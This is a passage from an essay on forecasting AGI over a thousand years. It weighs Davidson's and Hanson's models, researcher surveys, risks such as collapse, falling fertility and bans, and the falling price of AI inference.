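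I think this is the most serious weakness of the 73%, though it assumes that only people do research and that each 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of success, which makes a fixed workforce less likely to succeed each year. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly expected AI agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers. If they are right, research effort could keep growing long after the human workforce stops growing.

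Davidson's method also leaves out what AI systems have achieved. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and whether anyone had built AGI yet. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

An estimate based only on the fact that AGI has not arrived now leaves out evidence of progress that would raise it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from METR, an organization that measures which tasks AI systems can complete. On April 20, 2026, the best result was 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. By May 8, METR had added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had the same success rate on tasks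 that take 3.1 hours. The median expert in the institute's survey had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Software tasks are only one kind of work, however.

### Hanson's case for a long wait

Robin Hanson also takes an outside view of AI, but he uses much more of its history. As a student in 1983, he read about impressive AI demonstrations and concluded that machines would soon surpass people at most thinking. He left graduate school for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He later wrote that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go. That experience is one reason his median date is about 2150.

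In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, when people pointed to what machines could suddenly do. In the 1960s, some thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they had not appreciated how many other kinds of problems there are.

A demonstration in 2026 could mislead people in the same way, but AI companies' revenue is now better evidence, because customers who keep paying are harder to fool than an audience. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's summary of his forecasts, notes that this revenue has grown faster than personal-computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

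Hanson proposed using AI's share of income to judge when to worry about displacement. He observed that human workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. AI's share was tiny and rising slowly, and he thought the time to worry would be when it got high. The share is still small in 2026, since customers spend well under 1% of world output on AI. But it is no longer rising slowly, and a small share gives little reassurance if it grows fast enough. For example, a hypothetical share of 0.1% that doubled every year would pass one half in nine years. AI's share may not keep growing like that, but waiting until it is high could leave little warning before displacement.

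Hanson thinks progress usually consists of many small improvements, with only an occasional big one. Scientific citations fit this pattern in every field he knows of, and so does the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, was a larger step than usual, but thinks it was no larger than other big steps in the past seventy years of computing.

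Davidson's basic model assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year. Suppose the average wait is two hundred years. If success depends on one great discovery, the chance of making it next year is 0.5%. If success requires thousands of small improvements, the work will take roughly two hundred years, perhaps 10% more or less, and the chance of finishing next year is close to zero. Progress through small steps therefore makes AGI less likely in 2027 but more likely within a thousand years, because a two-hundred-year project with little variation is almost sure to finish by then.

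Small steps can also come quickly. Astral Codex Ten's forecast relies partly on METR's measurements, which show that the length of tasks AI can handle is growing exponentially. Hanson would expect a fairly regular trend like this one, but it doesn't imply that AGI will take a century.

Hanson's other evidence comes from researchers. They tend to predict human-level AI in forty or fifty years, but he trusts them more when they describe how far their own specialty has come in the past twenty years, because they then remember the problems they haven't solved. In 2012, he extrapolated from such answers that human-level AI would take at least a century, and possibly many centuries. If a specialty has come a tenth of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, the rest will take 180 years at the same pace. Even if it has come only a fiftieth of the way, the rest will take 980 years, just inside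 the thousand.

Hanson admits that the extrapolation works only if the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and they haven't. By Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. A researcher's memory of the previous twenty years may be of little use for predicting what happens under those conditions.

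In 2019 Hanson also said that experienced researchers agreed "pretty uniformly" that AGI was not close, and that he would be very surprised to hear one with broad experience say otherwise. Researchers clearly no longer agree on this. Field and colleagues found their interviewees divided on basic questions of timing, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, which is closer to Hanson's view of the difficulty. The poll is too small and informal to establish what the field as a whole believes.

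The last few years have weakened Hanson's reasons for expecting a long wait, but his date was never much of an objection to the thousand-year claim. If we take his date, 2150, as the median and spread the remaining probability using Davidson's formula, which allows for very late arrival, the chance that AGI arrives within a thousand years is about 89%. Hanson's newer worry, that civilization will decline first, would lower that chance much more than his doubts about AI do.

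### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people invited by mistake.

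The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Researchers had put that 50% date at 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A change in wording is unlikely to explain much of this shift, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the two earlier rounds. The 50% date was 18 years away at the end of 2024, down from 45 years in 2016.

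When the question was about automating every *occupation*, however, the 50% date was 2098. Inconsistencies like this make Hanson distrust surveys. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupations they couldn't do. He remembered the difference as about a factor of two, but in the latest survey it is a factor of four, with 18 years for tasks and 74 for occupations. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

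The people who answer these surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. We don't know which bias is larger.

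For a thousand-year claim, the probability left for "after 2100 or never" matters more than the median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines researchers' answers about tasks and occupations from an earlier round, and puts the chance that full automation becomes feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Respondents to the 2023 survey were also told to assume that science would continue without disruption, so the 80% would have to be lowered to account for collapse and similar disasters.

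The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more elaborate question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

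The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Predicting what a panel will agree on differs slightly from predicting AGI, because panelists might refuse to recognize it or recognize it too early. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, criticized how the institute had presented answers to a similarly worded question, and the institute corrected the report. Still, the definition is stricter than "nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can do", so a machine could count as AGI some time before the panel agreed it had arrived.

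If the panel's 80% estimate for AGI before 2100 is right, the chance of AGI before 3026 is at least 80%. If AGI arrived between 2100 and 3026 in half of the remaining cases, the chance would be 90%.

This estimate is open to doubt. Davidson's method, which ignores progress in AI, gave only 20% by 2100. Most of the difference between the two estimates presumably comes from what AI systems can now do and from judgments about where that leads. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all now expected AGI sooner, but none seemed especially reliable. Forecasters whose median dates were wrong by decades could also be wrong about the tail of the distribution.

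Forecasters' long-run estimates have changed less than their expected dates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave roughly 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but recent progress seems to have changed when forecasters expect AGI much more than whether they expect it, since they already thought it was likely.

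Some experts consider a late arrival even less likely. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016; online edition 2025) polled experts and found a median estimate of a 90% chance by 2075. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% of researchers said that nobody could ever build AGI. That figure is the share of researchers who hold this view, not the probability that it is true, and the other 96% may also have doubts.

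Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The blogger assigns the remaining 25% to later dates partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". That is sensible, but even if he is wrong about 2045, AGI could still arrive in 2145.

### Ten steps by 2043

A much lower estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be doing nearly all valuable human work by 2043, at no more than human cost. They listed ten requirements, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the results. The last column below covers whether each requirement could still stop AGI if people had a thousand years.

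| What has to go right | Their estimate | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | Needs time, if AGI is possible |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Needs time |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Needs time; affects price, not arrival |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Needs time; AGI can exist without them |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Needs time; mainly affects scale |
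| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% | Could block it for good |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Could block it for good if the pause never ends |
| No derailing war | 70% | A delay, unless civilization never recovers |
| No derailing pandemic | 90% | A delay, unless civilization never recovers |
| No derailing depression | 95% | A delay |

The five technical steps have a joint probability of about 1%, and the other five have a joint probability of 38%. Most of the pessimism is therefore about technology that might only arrive late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves think AGI is possible and likely, and they expect the odds to be substantially higher after 2043.

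The lowest estimate, for cost, is also very sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a hundred thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. It also assumes that hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by at most two within fifteen years. Transistors may be approaching physical limits, but AGI that costs $10,000 an hour would still be AGI, though its price would affect whether intelligence becomes cheap and who does most of the work.

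"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten probabilities, and acknowledges that this almost always gives a small number. It defends the method on the grounds that the steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that each estimate assumes the previous steps succeeded. That may be a fair defense for a twenty-year forecast, but the method shouldn't be extended to a thousand years by repeating it for each twenty-year period. If every period had a 30% chance of a derailing war, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be about 1 in 55 million, but AGI could still arrive after a war or a depression that only delayed it.

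Some of the risk from regulation and war also concerns whether AGI will spread after it has arrived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to act once computers can think and talk and their costs are falling, because people will fear for their jobs. They also imagine Russia lashing out after the United States has invented AGI. Their other example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, could come before AGI. They expect the sanctions that followed to shut down most of the world's AI chip production. That would delay AGI but wouldn't prevent it for a thousand years unless nobody ever rebuilt the industry.

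## What could prevent it for a thousand years

Even if people are able to build AGI, something might end the effort for good before they succeed. Let *a* again be the yearly rate at which AGI arrives, and write *h* for the yearly rate of permanent prevention. The chance that AGI comes first within *T* years is then, as before,

*a* / (*a* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *h*)*T*)).

The part in brackets is the chance that one of the two events happens within *T* years. The fraction is AGI's share of the combined rate. If AGI is ten times as likely as prevention in any year, it is also ten times as likely to come first.

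If *h* is 0.1% a year, or a little under 10% a century, the chance of AGI within a thousand years is again 91% when *a* is 1%, but only about 63% when *a* is 0.2%. In the slower case, there is also a 5% chance that neither event happens by 3026.

People who expect AGI to be difficult therefore have more reason to worry about catastrophes. If *a* is 1%, *h* would also have to be about 1% to reduce AGI's chance to one half, which is a 63% chance of permanent prevention every century. If *a* is 0.2%, an *h* of 0.19% is enough, or about 17% a century.

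### Collapse and recovery

A collapse from which people recover doesn't belong in *h*, because it delays the effort without ending it. The table keeps *h* at 0.1% and is based on the assumption that there is no risk of permanent prevention while research is stopped.

| Years of research lost | Chance of AGI if *a* is 1% | Chance of AGI if *a* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 63% |
| 300 | 91% | 59% |
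| 600 | 90% | 47% |
| 900 | 61% | 17% |

Six lost centuries hardly matter if AGI takes about a century of steady work, but they matter a good deal if it takes five.

A dark age that halted AI development would presumably halt existential risk too, since most of that risk comes from advanced technology, such as the tools to engineer a virus, that people would no longer have. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that asteroids and other natural dangers add very little to the risk that people create for themselves.

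If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the 80 million survivors would have to double their numbers between six and seven times to reach eight billion again. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that the Amish have doubled every 20 years for a century. At that rate, recovery would take about 130 years. At one doubling per millennium, the pace he gives for the world of a thousand years ago, it would take more than six thousand years. The recovery time therefore depends heavily on whether the survivors keep modern farming and medicine. They would have libraries and a great deal of scrap metal, but less coal that is easy to mine than there was at the start of the first industrial revolution.

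### Extinction and unrecoverable collapse

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, or about 0.18% a year. That includes a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that people fail to align with their values. Most of this AI risk doesn't belong in *h*, because AGI has to arrive before it can cause the catastrophe. Removing all of it leaves roughly 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. The chance of AGI within a thousand years is then about 93% in the fast case and 69% in the slow one.

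Familiar disasters account for little of the remaining 7%. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord gives nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in the next hundred years. He thinks either is much more likely to kill billions of people than to cause extinction or a collapse with no recovery. By his estimates, the main dangers outside AI are engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. War could make both worse. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war alone.

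These are Ord's personal judgments, which he offers only as orders of magnitude. Some critics think his figure for engineered pandemics is much too high. If the 0.07% is ten times too large, AGI's chance rises to 99% in the fast case and 84% in the slow one. His definition of existential catastrophe also includes worlds where civilization survives under a permanent tyranny, which might still build AGI. He regards the present as unusually dangerous, so applying this century's rate to the next nine probably overstates the risk. But a civilization that goes several centuries without AGI may invent weapons he never considered.

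### A shrinking population

Civilization could also run out of researchers. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde tells Thompson that 2023 was the first year the world's fertility rate fell below the level that keeps population constant. He expects the population to peak in about thirty years if the trend continues.

Extinction from low fertility alone would be slow. *Declining fertility rates* (2023) reproduces a calculation by Hanson that starts from a peak of ten billion people. The last people would die after 1,660 years at 1.4 children per woman, roughly the average in rich countries, or after 830 years at 1.0. Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely and worries more that innovation will stop long before then.

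Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows how that could happen. In his basic model, each person's income depends on the stock of ideas, *A*, and people come up with new ideas as they work. The stock grows at the rate

α*N*^λ / *A*^β,

where *N* is the population and the Greek letters are positive constants. The larger β is, the harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. If β were zero, a constant population would produce steady exponential growth. With a positive β, growth in a constant population slows but never stops, so living standards still rise without limit.

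If the population instead shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, the growth of knowledge slows so quickly that the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Suppose income per person is growing by 1% a year and the population is shrinking by 1% a year. If β is zero, income per person levels off at 2.7 times its present level. With more realistic values of β, between two and three, it levels off at only 1.6 to 1.9 times.

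Jones doesn't apply the model to AGI, but a similar calculation is easy. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to the number of people, starting at *a* and falling with the population at rate η. The chance that AGI ever arrives is then 1 − e^(−*a*/η). A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever does only as much total work as today's population would do in a century. The chance of AGI is therefore 63% if *a* starts at 1%, and only 18% if it starts at 0.2%, even with no risk of catastrophe. An endless decline would reduce the chance of AGI much more than the dangers on Ord's list.

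### Whether the decline would last

Jones says that his results are not a forecast and that evolution could eventually favor groups with high fertility, such as ultraorthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If the Amish in North America, who number about 400,000, kept doubling every 20 years, they would reach eight billion in a little under three centuries.

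Hanson expects something like this. He argues that cultures used to adapt through competition. There were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease or war removed the ones that did badly. Now there are a few large cultures whose elites share most of their values. These cultures are too rich and peaceful to die out quickly when they adopt habits that can't last, and the world changes much faster than it did. He sees falling fertility as the clearest symptom. On Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast he co-hosts, he says several centuries could pass before something revives fertility.

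Whoever inherits the world might not want to do AI research. Hanson suggests that groups like the Amish could reject open inquiry, and that if they later grew rich and connected, they could decline too. But people would have another chance to build AGI each time a civilization rose, and anyone willing to innovate in a society that had stopped innovating would face little competition. Losing three or even six centuries would barely affect the fast case in the table.

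Jones gives a less comfortable reason why a population decline might last. He imagines a planner who chooses the birth rate that is best for everyone, partly because more people have more ideas. If society waits too long to follow such a plan, there is already so much knowledge per person that an extra child's ideas add very little, and even the best plan leads to a shrinking population. In his calibration, this happens once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year. But this result describes what would be best given certain preferences, and if parents wanted four children for other reasons, the population would not keep shrinking.

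Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that people forget what they know. The economist Michael Kremer noted that Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, though he doubted that such losses mattered much for the world as a whole. If knowledge in the model decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall instead of leveling off as the population shrank.

### Whether AI would arrive first

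In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much progress remains before a long decline. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, so that total future innovation depends on total future output. An economy that halves every *H* years produces, over its whole future, only as much as one that doubles every *D* years produces in

*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

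years. He supposes that the economy keeps doubling every 24 years for another thirty years and then halves every sixty, which corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.5. The formula gives 43 years, so the world has about 73 years' worth of normal innovation left. With fertility rates from 1.05 to 1.68, the total ranges from 58 to 92 years' worth.

Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with that much innovation. He accepts that if people reached it in time, and cheaply enough, machines would replace the missing workers and the pause wouldn't happen. In his central case, the deadline is about 2097. His median date for human-level AI is 2150, which would be too late, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If they are roughly right, AGI will probably arrive before the decline can prevent it.

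AI could also offset a falling population without reaching human level. If better tools made each researcher 1% more productive every year, that would make up for a 1% yearly fall in the number of researchers. Countries could also employ more of their people in research, since only about one person in a thousand does it now. Gradually raising that share tenfold would keep the number of researchers constant for about 230 years while the population fell by 1% a year. This would be expensive, and some of the extra researchers would be less able, but a society that wanted AGI could probably do part of it.

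Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, thinks the AI boom makes forecasts beyond it almost impossible. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is out of reach for now, but people build billions of robots with human-level intelligence and automate nearly every job. Birth rates would then be a poor guide to how much work gets done. In another, AI progress slows dramatically for a reason that is hard to specify. Low fertility threatens the thousand-year claim only in a scenario like this second one.

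### What a ban would have to do

Governments could also ban AGI. To prevent it for a thousand years, they would have to keep finding and shutting down secret projects everywhere, through every war, revolution and change of opinion.

Violations of a ban are probably easiest to detect now, because training a leading model takes an enormous data center that is hard to hide. Detection should get harder as hardware and methods improve. If the cost of a given training run halved only once a decade, it would fall about a thousandfold in a century. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover chip design and much of computer science as well, or inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers.

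A ban on AGI would be hard to enforce because a country that cheats could gain a great deal while the others hold back. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but ran a huge secret biological weapons program until the early 1990s. Biological weapons are easier to give up than AGI, since they are hard to aim and have no commercial use.

There are older cases of people giving up a technology or refusing to adopt it:

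- *Guns in Japan.* The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking from the early 1600s, though they never abolished guns. There was also little fighting left to use them in. The policy lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan rearmed.
- *Printing in the Ottoman Empire.* The first press for books in Turkish opened in Istanbul in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned such printing or few readers wanted it. Jewish printers had worked in the city since the 1490s.

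Tasmania's losses lasted longer than either, but they happened because the island was cut off, not because a government imposed them. All three places changed when their people met outsiders who had kept the technology or developed it further.

If a ban on AGI has a constant chance of failing each year and lasts 250 years on average, it has only about a 2% chance of lasting a thousand. For an even chance, the average would have to be more than 1,400 years. If the ban failed after 250 years, researchers would still have 750 years to build AGI. A ban imposed in 2800 would need to hold for only 226 years, but AGI would probably have arrived before then.

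### Recent calls to stop or slow down

Few people who now want to halt AI development ask for a halt of anything close to a thousand years. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models. Delays like these are far too short to affect a forecast for 3026.

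Some proposed AI bans have no end date. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), a researcher argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI because humanity could otherwise lose control of its future and die out. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. That could take ten years, or it might never happen. The proposed ban on superintelligence is also narrower than a ban on AGI, since a machine could do nearly all human intellectual work without being superintelligent.

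Whether a ban on AGI becomes permanent may depend on what happens after the first few decades. If researchers learn to make AGI safe, a ban conditional on safety will end. If they don't, the agencies that enforce it may become permanent, and people who grew up without AGI may not miss it.

### A world government that never lets go

The historical cases may be a poor guide to a worldwide ban, because there would be no outsiders to end it. Hanson fears a world government that blocks growth, which would also have no outsiders, and he finds it more plausible than he did a decade ago.

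Part of Hanson's argument comes from astronomy. Perhaps 10²⁴ planets could have produced a civilization large enough to change the look of its galaxy, yet nobody has seen one. Something must make it extremely unlikely that dead matter will give rise to such a civilization, and he calls this the Great Filter. If a factor of a hundred of the filter still lies ahead of humanity, our descendants have only a 1% chance of becoming that large. He finds it hard to think of a disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, so he guesses that the most likely remaining filter is a government that forbids expansion.

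This is weak evidence that a government will prevent AGI. Hanson acknowledges that the easiest place to put the filter is at the beginning of life, which humanity has already passed. The argument is also about expansion through space over a million years, and a world government might use AGI at home while forbidding anyone to leave the solar system. The empty sky also isn't evidence that AGI usually kills its makers, because the machines could expand in their makers' place.

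Permanent prohibition would have to add 0.03% a year to raise *h* from the 0.07% that remains of Ord's estimate to 0.1%. That is about 3% a century, which seems high for a kind of ban that has no precedent. But the shoguns had to rely on officials and informers. A modern government can monitor far more people at much lower cost, and AI systems well short of AGI could do much of the monitoring.

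## How cheap intelligence can become

The cheap-intelligence claim requires machine thinking to become much cheaper than human thinking after AGI arrives. The price of what AI can already do has fallen very quickly, though the rate depends on the unit of measurement.

### Three units of price

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, usually a few letters or a word. Customers want finished tasks, and the price of a task is roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Dividing that price by the hours a person would take to do the same task gives a price per hour of equivalent human work, which can be compared with the cost of an employee.

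These prices can move in different directions. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to review a contract, which would take a lawyer two hours. The review costs $1, or 50 cents per hour of the lawyer's work. A year later, a new model costs $5 per million tokens but reasons for longer and uses 400,000 tokens, so the review costs $2. The new model can also use two million tokens, costing $10, to draft a set of contracts that would take the lawyer forty hours. A firm that buys one review and one set of drafts pays $12 for 42 hours of the lawyer's work, or about 29 cents an hour. The price of a token has halved, the price of a review has doubled, and the price of an hour of the lawyer's work has fallen by 43%.

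Token and task prices have also diverged in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI calculates in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching it fell roughly threefold, so each token had become almost three times as expensive.

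Most studies of AI prices measure what METR (2026) calls "expenditure at fixed score", the least one has to spend to reach a chosen test score. This measure has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score at any price, so it can't give a price for AGI, only for abilities that some AI system already has.

### How fast prices have fallen

For its first estimate, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model at each date that could reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, matching GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024. Across six benchmarks, prices per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Some of these trends rest on very few prices, since Epoch required only four. Epoch also left out reasoning models because they use so many more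 tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which let them include reasoning models. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their data on software engineering were too thin to rule out zero progress.

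Luke Emberson and David Roodman revisited the question for Epoch in September 2026. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report from Pplware, gives their results for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. By their method, the price of DNA sequencing fell only 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per GPQA Diamond question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.0004 a question.

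The cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. A forecast based on how fast the cost of the newest abilities is falling would therefore overestimate how cheap they eventually become.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by looking at the whole market instead of only its cheapest models. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Companies cut the prices of existing models by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models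 that were better but cost about the same.

Even the 40% decline depends on which months and benchmarks Zhu includes. The whole decline happened in 2025, and starting in February 2025 instead of January reduces the estimate to 35%. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data reduces it to 29%, and the interval then includes a rise in price.

The time window matters even more for the price of a completed task. Zhu calculated the change over three periods. The price rose by 36% a year from April 2025, more than doubled from September 2025, and fell by 38% from March 2026. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes both a rise and a fall, so Zhu withdrew an earlier finding that the price per task had changed. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data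 also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's newer study, too few to test its 13-fold figure.

The table shows what something that costs $100 today would cost in a year at each rate.

| Estimate | Unit | Whose prices it follows | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate (median) | Token | Cheapest model that reaches a score | $2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Test question | Cheapest model that reaches a score | $8 |
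| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | Models that offer the best value | $10–20 |
| Zhu | Token | Models across the market | $60 |

A customer who switched to the cheapest adequate model every month could save about as much as Epoch's figures suggest, but few do. Zhu's figure is probably closer to what a typical customer saves, although it is based on list prices, which exclude private discounts.

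Even Zhu's rate is fast on the scale of a thousand years. If the first AGI cost $10,000 an hour, a steady fall of 40% a year would bring it below $25 in about twelve years. The rate therefore matters less than whether the decline would stop before machine thinking became cheaper than human thinking.

### The best models get more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model was rising three- to eighteenfold a year. Developers were getting higher scores partly from larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of computation falls by 90% but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as much computation, the better answer costs ten times as much.

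Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the firm's index of general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at about a third of the cost per task, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth of Sol's cost. Fable 5 therefore cost about fifteen times as much per task as Luna for nine more points.

The first AGI will presumably be a frontier model too, so it could be too expensive for most work. Toby Ord thinks such high costs could last. He argues that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but not the cost of running the model for each one.

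Epoch replies that an ability doesn't stay expensive for long. In its example, an AI first becomes able to reproduce a complex piece of software at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. Epoch admits that the decline might slow, since very small models may be unable to do complicated work however well people train them. Benchmark scores also tend to overstate how capable cheap models are. I think Epoch's argument is stronger over a long period, because Ord gives a reason why each new ability starts out expensive, but not why it would stay that way.

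### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices by studying open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that offered the best value, and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones. Shrinking profit margins may explain the difference, a factor of about 1.15. Better chips account for another factor of 1.4, since the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year. That leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and smaller models. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor for competition is 2.5 by the same calculation. All these estimates have wide margins of error.

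Developers have found several ways to do the same work with less computation. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. They can also build a model so that only part of it runs for each token, or train it to reason more briefly.

Some of these savings require spending more on training. A small model can match a larger one if its developer trains it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times as much training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. The extra training saves money overall if millions of people use the model, but not if a few people use it once a month.

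OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, three weeks after releasing it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of using Sol to find calculations it could skip or do in advance, so that chips spent less time idle. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from efficiency and how much from competition. The difference matters in the long run because competition can only push prices down to cost, while better methods can keep lowering the cost.

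### The brain's electricity bill

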